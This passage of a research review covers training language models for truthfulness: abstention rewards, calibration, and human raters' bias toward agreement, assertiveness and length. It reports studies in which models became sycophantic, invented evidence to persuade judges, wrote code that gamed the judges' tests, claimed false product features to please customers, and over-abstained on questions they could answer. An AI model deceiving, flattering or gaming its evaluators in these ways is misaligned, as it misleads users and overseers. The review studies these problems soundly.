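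These results are for Llama 3.1 8B answering from memory. The training questions came from Natural Questions. BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, was new to the model.

| Training | Natural Questions: right / wrong / abstained | BioASQ: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| none | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0% | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3% |
| right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0% | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8% | 27.9 / 6.5 / 65.6% |
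| +1/0/−1 reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6% | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0% |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6% | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8% |

KARL gives more right answers than the fixed reward, and more wrong ones. Part of the reason may be that it demands less confidence. Suppose that each answer to a question has a chance $p$ of being right, and that seven of eight samples contain an answer. If the eighth is an abstention, it earns +1 only if the other seven are all wrong, which has probability $(1-p)^7$. On average, abstaining therefore pays only if

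$$(1-p)^7 > p,$$

which holds for $p$ below about 20%. The fixed reward puts the break-even point at 50%. To separate the effect of adapting to the question from the effect of a lower threshold, one would have to compare KARL with a fixed reward of about −0.6, but the experiments use only 0.

Whether the additional right answers justify the additional errors depends on the model. For Llama on Natural Questions, KARL added about 8 right answers and 5 wrong ones per hundred questions, compared with the fixed reward. For Qwen2.5 7B, it added 14 right and 19 wrong. Qwen's right answers rose from 11.9% to 26.3% and its wrong answers from 5.1% to 24.2%, while abstentions fell from 83.0% to 49.5%. The paper's combined reliability score is higher for KARL in both cases. A user who gives errors and right answers equal weight would prefer the fixed reward for Qwen, provided they can accept a model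 that answers one question in six.

A better test of adaptation comes from work on search agents, models that look things up in several steps before answering. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, call their method AWA-RL. They first measure how often a model without abstention answers each training question correctly. If this share is $p$, an abstention earns

$$1 - p^{\gamma},$$

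while a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The constant $\gamma$, which they call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1, and lowering it makes abstention less attractive. For a question that the model gets right a quarter of the time, $\gamma = 1$ gives a reward of 0.75 for abstaining, much more than the 0.25 that answering earns on average. With $\gamma = 0.2$, abstaining earns 0.24, so the two options are nearly equal. A further correction lowers the reward when the model abstains more than expected across a whole batch of questions, and raises it when the model abstains less.

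Zhang and colleagues compared many settings of the fixed and adaptive rewards for Qwen2.5 7B. The figures are averages over three sets of questions that require combining facts. "Prepared" models had first learned to search from 5,000 examples written by a larger model.

| Starting point | Abstention reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unprepared | fixed, 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
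| unprepared | fixed, 0.05 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| unprepared | adaptive, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| prepared | fixed, 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| prepared | fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| prepared | fixed, 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| prepared | adaptive, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| prepared | adaptive, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 50.9% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| prepared | adaptive, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% |

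The unprepared model needed the adaptive reward to work at all. Without it, rewarding an abstention a twentieth as much as a right answer was enough to make the model stop answering, since finishing a search is hard and abstaining is easy. The prepared model benefited only a little. When abstention rates were similar under the two kinds of reward (22.5% and 23.9%), the adaptive one gave 2 more right answers per hundred questions and slightly fewer errors. Adaptation thus seems to matter mainly for keeping training stable, and good examples beforehand can provide much of that stability.

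*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the +1/0/−1 reward but adjusts how strongly it acts on abstentions. It divides the abstention's score by the standard deviation as usual, then adds $1 - 2\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of right answers among the attempts in a group. In the eight-answer example, 2 of 6 attempts are right, so the score rises from 0.30 to 0.63. The adjustment is positive when $\hat p$ is below 0.5 and negative when it is above, which strengthens the push toward abstaining in the first case and toward answering in the second, but leaves the break-even point at 50%. Putting the same quantity directly into the reward shifted the group's mean and weakened the signal from right answers to hard questions, and average accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

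The evidence for TIAR is weak. The paper reports accuracy, abstention recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained), abstention precision (the share of its abstentions that were justified) and an F1 score that combines recall and precision. It does not give the share of all questions on which a model was wrong or abstained. On AbstentionBench, a large benchmark for abstention, TIAR had a higher F1 than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 sets, which is close to what chance would produce, and each result comes from a single training run. Average accuracy was 72.6% for TIAR and 72.7% for the fixed reward. According to the abstract, TIAR has the best F1 in five of six categories, but in the main results it leads alone in one category for Llama and two for Qwen, and ties for first in one more for each.

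### Stated confidence and separate admissions

All of these methods force an all-or-nothing choice. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model answer every question and state its confidence as a number. The reward for a right answer is combined with the Brier score, the proper scoring rule discussed above. The logarithmic score, also a proper scoring rule, would not work. Its penalties have no upper limit, so a model less than about 65% sure of its best answer would earn more by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

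One experiment trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions that came with several paragraphs of text. Two thirds of the questions lacked some or all of the relevant paragraphs. The experiment measured calibration by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | Six other sets: right | Calibration error |
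|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| the same, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The results for right-or-wrong rewards match those of a model that always claims to be certain, whose confidence would be 37 points too high at 63% accuracy. The calibration reward almost eliminated this gap between confidence and accuracy, and barely reduced accuracy. On new kinds of question, the gap was still 21 points, half its size before training.

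A model could reach a calibration error of zero without knowing anything about individual answers, by stating its overall accuracy, 62%, every time. Its Brier penalty would be 0.236, only a little worse than the trained model's 0.21. The paper also measures how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. Training raised this from 54% to 69% on HotpotQA, and from 54% to 68% on the other sets. The model therefore learned mainly how often it is right overall, and to a lesser extent which answers to doubt.

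The number of false answers hardly changed, and 38% of the answers on HotpotQA were still wrong. Stated confidence helps only if the user reads it or a program withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. Its advantage over training a model to say "I don't know" is that each user can choose the threshold after training.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI reward a model's admissions separately from its answers. After its reply, the model writes a "confession" that says whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and does not affect the reward for the reply, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it made something up. They trained GPT-5-Thinking this way and tested it in situations that provoke hallucination and other misbehaviour. The model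 often admitted what it had done, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. However, the confession reward does not encourage more truthful replies, and the model cannot confess to errors it does not recognise.

### Knowing one's limits or answering less

Any model can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions, even if it picks them at random. A comparison with the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards shows how much better than random the abstaining models did, because that model indicates how many questions they could have answered correctly. Random abstentions would remove right and wrong answers in proportion to how often each occurs. Perfectly chosen abstentions would replace right answers only after all the errors were gone.

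| Method and test | Abstained | Right, if at random | Right, actual | Right, if perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, CRAG with documents | 24.0% | 46% | 56.6% | 60% |
| +1/0/−1 reward, Natural Questions (Gao and colleagues) | 53.6% | 26% | 34.9% | 46% |
| KARL, Natural Questions | 40.6% | 33% | 42.7% | 56% |
| AWA-RL, prepared, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 19.2% | 45% | 52.9% | 55% |

All of them chose when to abstain clearly better than random. TruthRL and AWA-RL, which had documents or a search tool, closed about three quarters of the gap between random and perfect selection. KARL and the fixed reward, with models answering from memory, each closed only about two fifths. By this estimate, KARL was no better than the fixed reward at choosing when to abstain, and its higher accuracy came from abstaining less. The estimate is rough, because training with abstentions may also have reduced the number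 of questions a model could answer correctly if it had to answer all of them.

On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest, while the models trained by SFT or with right-or-wrong rewards were wrong nearly every time. But as with R-Tuning, the model may only have learned to recognise questions that are hard for language models in general, rather than its own limits, and none of these experiments rules this out.

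Models trained to abstain tend to do so on new subjects too, but less reliably on the right questions. Wei and colleagues trained models on factual questions and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model trained with R-Tuning abstained on 91% of the problems and solved 2%, although the untrained model had solved 83%. The one trained with TruthRL abstained on 3% and solved 85%. A reward like TruthRL's did worse in experiments by Gao and colleagues, where it lowered Llama's accuracy on BioASQ from 55.8% to 39.0%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%, errors fell from 33.6% to 18.5%, and abstentions rose from 2.1% to 28.1%. With KARL, accuracy on these tasks was 62.5%, with 26.2% errors and 11.3% abstentions.

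## Studies of what human raters reward

The rewards for abstaining all depend on a reference answer. Most requests don't have one, so developers ask people which of two answers is better. Whether this makes a model more truthful depends on what people choose when truth conflicts with other things they like, such as agreement, confidence or detail. Several research groups have measured these choices, either by reanalysing comparisons that raters had made for training or by showing raters answers that the researchers already knew to be true or false.

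### Agreement with the user

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to write multiple-choice tests for sycophancy. In these tests, a user introduces themselves, reveals a view on a subject such as politics or philosophy, and asks what the model thinks. Models trained with RLHF tended to repeat the user's view, and larger models did so more often. The study did not establish the cause.

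Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the training data. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of the dataset that Bai and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then predicted the crowdworker's choice:

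$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of the feature. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, managed about 72%, so the 23 features predicted raters' choices almost as well as a full reward model did.

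With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped an answer win. Strong optimization ($\beta = 0.1$) would turn an advantage of 56% to 44% into odds of 11 to 1, but it would also enlarge the advantage of truthful answers, so these weights alone do not predict whether agreement or truth would win. GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful, so any falsehood it missed would have counted as true.

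A preference for agreement does no harm when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid before it rated the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. This procedure matched human verdicts on about 92% of 398 examples. They applied it to three datasets: HH-RLHF, the crowdworker dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, usually from two different models; and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries each chose among four answers.

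| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Equally | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Part of this preference was legitimate. On valid factual claims, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, −2.3 in Community Alignment, and 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. From low to high stakes, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Chatbot Arena voters but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among HH-RLHF crowdworkers.

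The preference for agreement varies widely with the setting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters pick what they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators judge with values more explicitly in mind. The datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them, so the instructions to raters may not be the main reason for the difference. The eight types of claim in the main results do not include false factual claims, the most important case for truthfulness. The gaps are also not adjusted for other qualities of the answers, which Sharma and colleagues tried to hold constant in their regression.

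### A correction against a convincing falsehood

Sharma and colleagues also tested raters directly on 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA and a podcast that debunks health fads, and GPT-4 generated the rest. In each test, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. They prepared a bare correction, a correction that explains why the user is wrong, and an answer that agrees with the user. To make the agreeing answer as convincing as possible, they used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 versions.

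The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the falsehood above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The main reason is probably that the bare corrections lacked explanations, because the reward model usually scored a correction above the falsehood when it gave reasons. For the misconceptions that Claude 2 itself rated most likely to be true, however, the reward model still scored the falsehood above a correction with reasons 45% of the time.

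Five crowdworkers compared each falsehood with its explained correction, without internet access or other fact-checking tools. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing answer did not flatter them. Their mistakes are better explained by being unable to tell which answer was true than by wanting agreement. Raters might have done worse if they had held the misconceptions themselves, and would probably have done better if they could have looked up the facts.

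Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model reduced the tendency to adopt a user's suggested answer. It also reduced mimicry, which the researchers measured by attributing a poem to the wrong poet and checking whether the model repeated the mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, mimicry increased, as did the tendency to judge a text more favourably when the user liked it. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage, so pretraining and SFT had also contributed. The mixed effects fit later tests by Shapira and colleagues, in which public reward models favoured endorsement on only a minority of prompts.

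### Confident style and missed errors

Raters who can't check a claim may rely on how it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them from language models. One group marked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. Another group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misrepresentation of the source material lowered it much less.

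That result may mean that the people giving overall scores cared little about factual errors, or that they didn't notice them. A second experiment, with 1,500 texts, at least partly supports the second explanation. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, and in simple or complex language. They then checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'.

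The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, missing more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They thought cautious texts contained more errors than ordinary texts, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language did not mislead the crowdworkers in the same way. They found about as many errors in complex texts as in others, although the researchers found fewer.

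Training on such verdicts could penalise a model for admitting uncertainty, even when its caution makes it more accurate. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), though this could partly mean that better answers sound more assertive. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than a Cohere model trained without it. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence because the two models differ in other ways. They also acknowledge that their own checks, which they used as the ground truth, are not strictly unbiased.

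Raters' general impression of a text can also affect how they judge its facts. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a text with the wrong request. The crowdworkers correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the instructions had told them to judge facts independently of the request.

Length also influences which answer raters prefer. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters judged 300 comparisons again after the researchers regenerated the lower-quality output to reverse which output was longer. About 66% of the raters' original above-chance preference for the better output was associated with length. If they had originally chosen the better output 80% of the time, for example, length would account for about 20 of the 30 percentage points above chance. The estimate depends on an assumption about how the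 original and altered comparisons relate, but it suggests that raters can choose the better answer because of its length, which doesn't always indicate quality.

### Verdicts under a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model makes raters easier to fool. People judged the model's output from before and after reinforcement learning.

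One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and a judge had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The judges were 35 experienced readers hired through a freelance site, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could see the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long and would take an ordinary reader 15 minutes to read. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run the program and write tests for it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced an output.

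The researchers trained small models with PPO on three rewards. For QuALITY, they used one reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and another fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually tried only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
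|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Judges approved more outputs although correctness barely improved. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how convincing its wrong outputs were. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The trained reading model made up more plausible evidence, including invented economic statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' own tests.

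Lack of effort by the judges doesn't explain the change. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. The flawed rewards seem to be the cause, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled the judges far less often.

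A later review of the code casts serious doubt on these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. They fixed the problems in one of the three settings, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't question the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The rerun covered only one setting, so it doesn't refute the results from the other two, but the large increases in the table are no longer good evidence of what ordinary RLHF does.

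The criticism concerns the training, so it has less bearing on people's judgments of the models before reinforcement learning. At that stage, people approved more than 40% of the wrong answers in the reading task and about 30% of the wrong programs. The tasks were hard and time was short, so these rates would be too high for simple questions or for experts with time to check. Still, they show that experienced people can miss many errors even with the source in front of them and a financial incentive to be right.

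### When the rater cannot see the facts

A shopping assistant may know that a television lacks a feature while the customer sees only its price. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, used this situation to study statements made without regard to truth, which is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt meant by "bullshit". They compare a model's claims with an estimate of its beliefs. For each statement, $p$ is the probability that the model gives to "true" in a multiple-choice question, and $y$ is 1 if it claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

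$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|, \qquad r(p,y) = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average beliefs behind the two kinds of claim, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs and $q$ is the share of statements claimed to be true.

Suppose a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If the model affirms the first two and denies the others, the index is 0.01. If it also affirms the third, the index is 0.35. If it affirms only the first and last, the index is 1. A model that denies what it believes and affirms what it doesn't also scores 0.01. The index therefore measures indifference rather than dishonesty, and only the sign of $r$ distinguishes a model that consistently lies from an honest one. The index doesn't depend on whether the beliefs are correct, and it is undefined for a model that affirms everything.

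The main experiment used 1,200 shopping scenarios, each in three versions. The assistant's private information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, that it lacked it, or nothing either way. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature:

| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
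| no information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the index rose by about 0.29. The model's beliefs, as measured by the multiple-choice questions, changed less than its claims did, so it seems to have become less honest rather than more confused. It also more often made statements that were literally true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. These statements were associated with nearly twice as much harm to customers as before.

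The trained models came from an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Although the method is called RLHF, Llama 3.1 70B, rather than a person, played the customer and supplied the preferences. The experiment shows what can happen when a reward depends on the satisfaction of a judge that can't see the facts, but not how often human raters would believe the false claims. Deceptive language increased much less on the two other test sets, which covered other kinds of advice and political questions. Another model, o3-mini, labelled the deceptive language. Its labels matched the majority verdict of human participants 70 to 90% of the time, but the participants agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

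### Which remedies researchers have tested

Giving raters better information has the most support. One way is to provide references, though GopherCite's raters approved quotations that supported false answers. Liang and colleagues tested another, in which raters learn the outcome of following the advice before they judge it. In their shopping task, the simulated customer chose a product, found out whether it met the requirement, and then compared the two conversations. Because the researchers simulate the outcome independently of the conversation, a persuasive answer can change what a rater expects without affecting the outcome.

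When judges gave their preference immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's actual benefit fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. When judges saw simulated outcomes first, both rose. In a study with human users, people also made better decisions and were more satisfied with models trained on simulated outcomes. Although the training covered only shopping, these models were more accurate on TruthfulQA than models trained on immediate preferences. The method needs an outcome that exposes the error, and someone who reads a false date in a biography may never find out it was wrong.

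There is much less evidence on whether giving raters more time helps. None of these experiments gave raters different time limits for the same task. One of the reward models used by Wen and colleagues had learned from people who judged without a time limit, yet approval of wrong answers still rose by 24 points after training on it. That would suggest that more time alone is not enough, but Chandna and colleagues criticised the code used in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

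Model-written critiques could point raters to errors that are easy to miss, and two models in a debate could do this for each other's claims. Researchers have built both kinds of assistance, along with tools that generate tests for programs. According to Wen and colleagues, William Saunders and colleagues included a test on subtle, misleading errors in their 2022 work on critiques, but most other researchers working on such assistance did not. Methods that help raters find ordinary mistakes may not work as well on answers that training has made more convincing.

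Rating truth and helpfulness separately would stop a pleasant style from outweighing a factual error in a single score. Separate ratings and an overall ranking can lead to different conclusions. In *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026), two graduate students with legal training rated four systems on completeness, factual grounding and legal correctness, and also ranked them overall. One system had the best separate ratings, but the students preferred another in the ranking. With only 27 questions and two raters, the study shows that the choice of format can matter, but not which format is closer to the truth. Separate ratings let a developer give truth more weight, but they don't help raters recognise errors. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues marked factual errors separately and still missed more of them in assertive texts.

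Hosking and colleagues also recommend using trained raters who have an incentive to be accurate, or carefully combining several verdicts. Using trained, motivated raters is sensible but may not be enough for hard tasks, since the experienced judges of long passages also had a financial incentive. Combining verdicts cancels out individual mistakes, but not a misconception that most raters share.

Some of the bias can be reduced without new human judgments. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees, then had the Claude 2 reward model score the answers. Selecting answers with this version consistently gave less sycophantic results, but it did much worse than an ideal selector that always identified which answer was true. When the ideal selector chose from 4,096 answers, about 25% of its selections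 for the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic, compared with about 75% under the ordinary reward model. The answers came from a model told to be sycophantic, which made the test especially severe.

The problem remains when an automated judge replaces people, because someone still has to specify what the judge should reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading criteria, then used these to train a model with 3 billion parameters. When the criteria emphasised such values, the trained model wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than when the criteria suppressed them. The researchers had selected these values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values shifted agreement in both directions. For human preference data, they propose recruiting more representative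 raters and rebalancing the examples so that agreement doesn't earn the most reward where a correction is needed. They have not trained a model on data rebalanced this way.

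## Experiments on the trade-off with helpfulness and task performance

Raters and automated judges score several qualities at once, so training that improves one can make another worse. A model trained for truthfulness may answer fewer questions, give less detail in each answer, or do worse on tasks unrelated to the training. Researchers often treat these three separate effects as a single trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. An over-refusal rate measures the first effect, and the number of true claims per answer measures the second. Detecting the third, called the alignment tax, requires testing the model on unrelated tasks.

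A model can incur one of these costs without the others. Curated examples of abstention made Llama 2 decline questions it could have answered, but hardly affected its replies to everyday requests. The first cost can even come from the prompt alone. Ouyang and colleagues gave TruthfulQA to the largest GPT-3 after reinforcement learning. With the default prompt, 75.5% of its answers were true and 75.2% were both true and informative. When the prompt told it to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the figures were 94.4% and 58.8%. Per hundred questions, the instruction removed 19 false answers and 16 answers that were both true and informative. The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so its ability on other tasks can't have changed. (The figures come from the automated scorer that overrated models of this kind.)

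Training for general helpfulness can also make a model less truthful, and several experiments have measured that cost.

### What InstructGPT lost on other tasks

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks after each stage of training. The table shows the largest models' scores when the prompt contained no solved examples. SQuAD and DROP consist of questions about a passage, and those in DROP often require arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a text.

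| Task | GPT-3 | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning | The same, with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Part of the loss may come from the format of the answers. SQuAD and DROP scores measure overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that replies in full sentences loses points even when it is right. When the prompt contained a few solved examples, the SFT model scored 35.9 on DROP, slightly more than GPT-3's 35.3. After reinforcement learning, the model still scored only 27.8, so format can't explain the whole loss.

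The remedy adds a third term to the RLHF objective, which rewards the model for continuing to predict pretraining text well:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

The added term recovered 78% of the performance lost on SQuAD and 69% of that lost on translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. On DROP it recovered only 15% without examples in the prompt, but 74% with them. Raters liked the models about equally with and without the term.

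Ouyang and colleagues tested a seemingly simpler solution, a stronger drift penalty, on their smallest model. Raising $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value did not restore the scores and made the model much worse at earning the reward. Using GPT-3 instead of the SFT model as the reference gave similar results. The stronger penalty probably failed because it applies only to answers to the training prompts, whereas pretraining text covers far more of what a model can do.

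The remedy, mixing in pretraining text, also reduced truthfulness. Across three model sizes and three prompts, it lowered the share of true TruthfulQA answers in all nine cases, and the share of answers that were both true and informative in seven. With the default prompt, the share of true and informative answers fell by about six points for the largest model and from 52.4% to 28.5% for the smallest. The automated scorer makes the exact sizes of these drops doubtful, but the direction is plausible because pretraining text contains the popular falsehoods that TruthfulQA asks about.

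Yong Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied another remedy, which averages the parameters of the model before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

Averaging gives the old model at $\alpha = 0$ and the new one at $\alpha = 1$. It takes no further training, so a developer can test many values of $\alpha$. Averaging may undo some of the wanted changes, including any gain in truthfulness, along with the unwanted ones, so the tests have to cover both kinds of change.

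A model can score lower on benchmarks without being less useful. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. In 85% of comparisons, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues still wanted a low alignment tax, meaning little performance lost to alignment training, because a high one gives developers a reason to use more capable models that haven't had this training.

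### Preference data with no test for truth

InstructGPT's raters had instructions about truthfulness. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) instead studied the effect of applying the standard procedure to general preference data. They used about 100,000 pairs from the crowdworker dataset HH-RLHF to train four models, Llama 7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained each model with SFT to reproduce the preferred responses, then trained one copy further with PPO and another with DPO.

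Li and colleagues tested the models on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, which has four or five options per question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the models and both algorithms, and SFT caused most of the fall. The 25% is probably relative to the starting accuracy, because the 31% gain they report on a test of ethics is relative. The error rate on that test fell from 56.8% to an average of 39.3%, a drop of 31% from the starting value. In that case, a model that began at 32% on TruthfulQA would end at 24%, about what guessing would give.

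The role of SFT fits the imitation argument. A language model wrote both responses in each pair, and a crowdworker chose one. SFT trains Llama and Pythia to imitate the chosen response, even when it is only less bad than the other. Nobody had checked the responses for truth or matched them to either model's existing knowledge.

The test required the model to repeat the right option in its reply, and before training the four models repeated one of the options in 92 to 100% of cases. Training on conversations may have made them more likely to chat than to copy an option, which could explain some of the fall. The replies can also be hard to score. In one example from the paper, the model gives the number of the true option followed by the text of a false one.

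Li and colleagues suspect that preference training makes models agree with users. In another of their tests, the share of stereotyped statements that models agreed with rose from under 40% to over 80%, again mainly because of SFT. But "yes" was the biased answer to every question in that test and the right answer to every question in the ethics test, where models had to say whether a wrong action was wrong. A model that had only learned to say "yes" more often would look both more biased and more ethical, which is the pattern they found. The multiple-choice truthfulness test doesn't have this flaw.

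To find the training examples responsible, Li and colleagues estimated how much the loss on a model's test answers would change if each example counted slightly more in training. For truthfulness in the largest Pythia model, a few examples accounted for most of the estimated effect of SFT. Removing them might prevent much of the decline in truthfulness, but Li and colleagues do not report retraining a model without them.

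These losses seem to contradict the gains in earlier experiments, but the experiments differ in three ways:

- **Labels.** The data recorded which response a crowdworker liked better. FactTune's labels came from checking claims, and WebGPT's raters looked first for unsupported information.
- **Models.** The large models that Bai and colleagues trained on the same kind of preference data improved on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues expect their own result to hold for larger models, but this comparison gives a reason to doubt it.
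- **Measures.** A model can become worse at choosing among printed options while its written answers become more truthful. InstructGPT's reported gains came from written answers.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The drop is good evidence that ordinary preference data can make small models less truthful by this measure, but it provides little evidence about the effect of preference data that reward truth.

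### Confident errors after post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues studied how confident models are when they are wrong. They compared five open models before and after their developers' post-training (all training after pretraining). Each model answered 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers both well-known and obscure people, places and works. They measured a model's confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer, and counted wrong answers with at least 95% confidence as confident errors.

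The last two columns show how often the models were wrong when their confidence reached 95%, calculated from the paper's counts:

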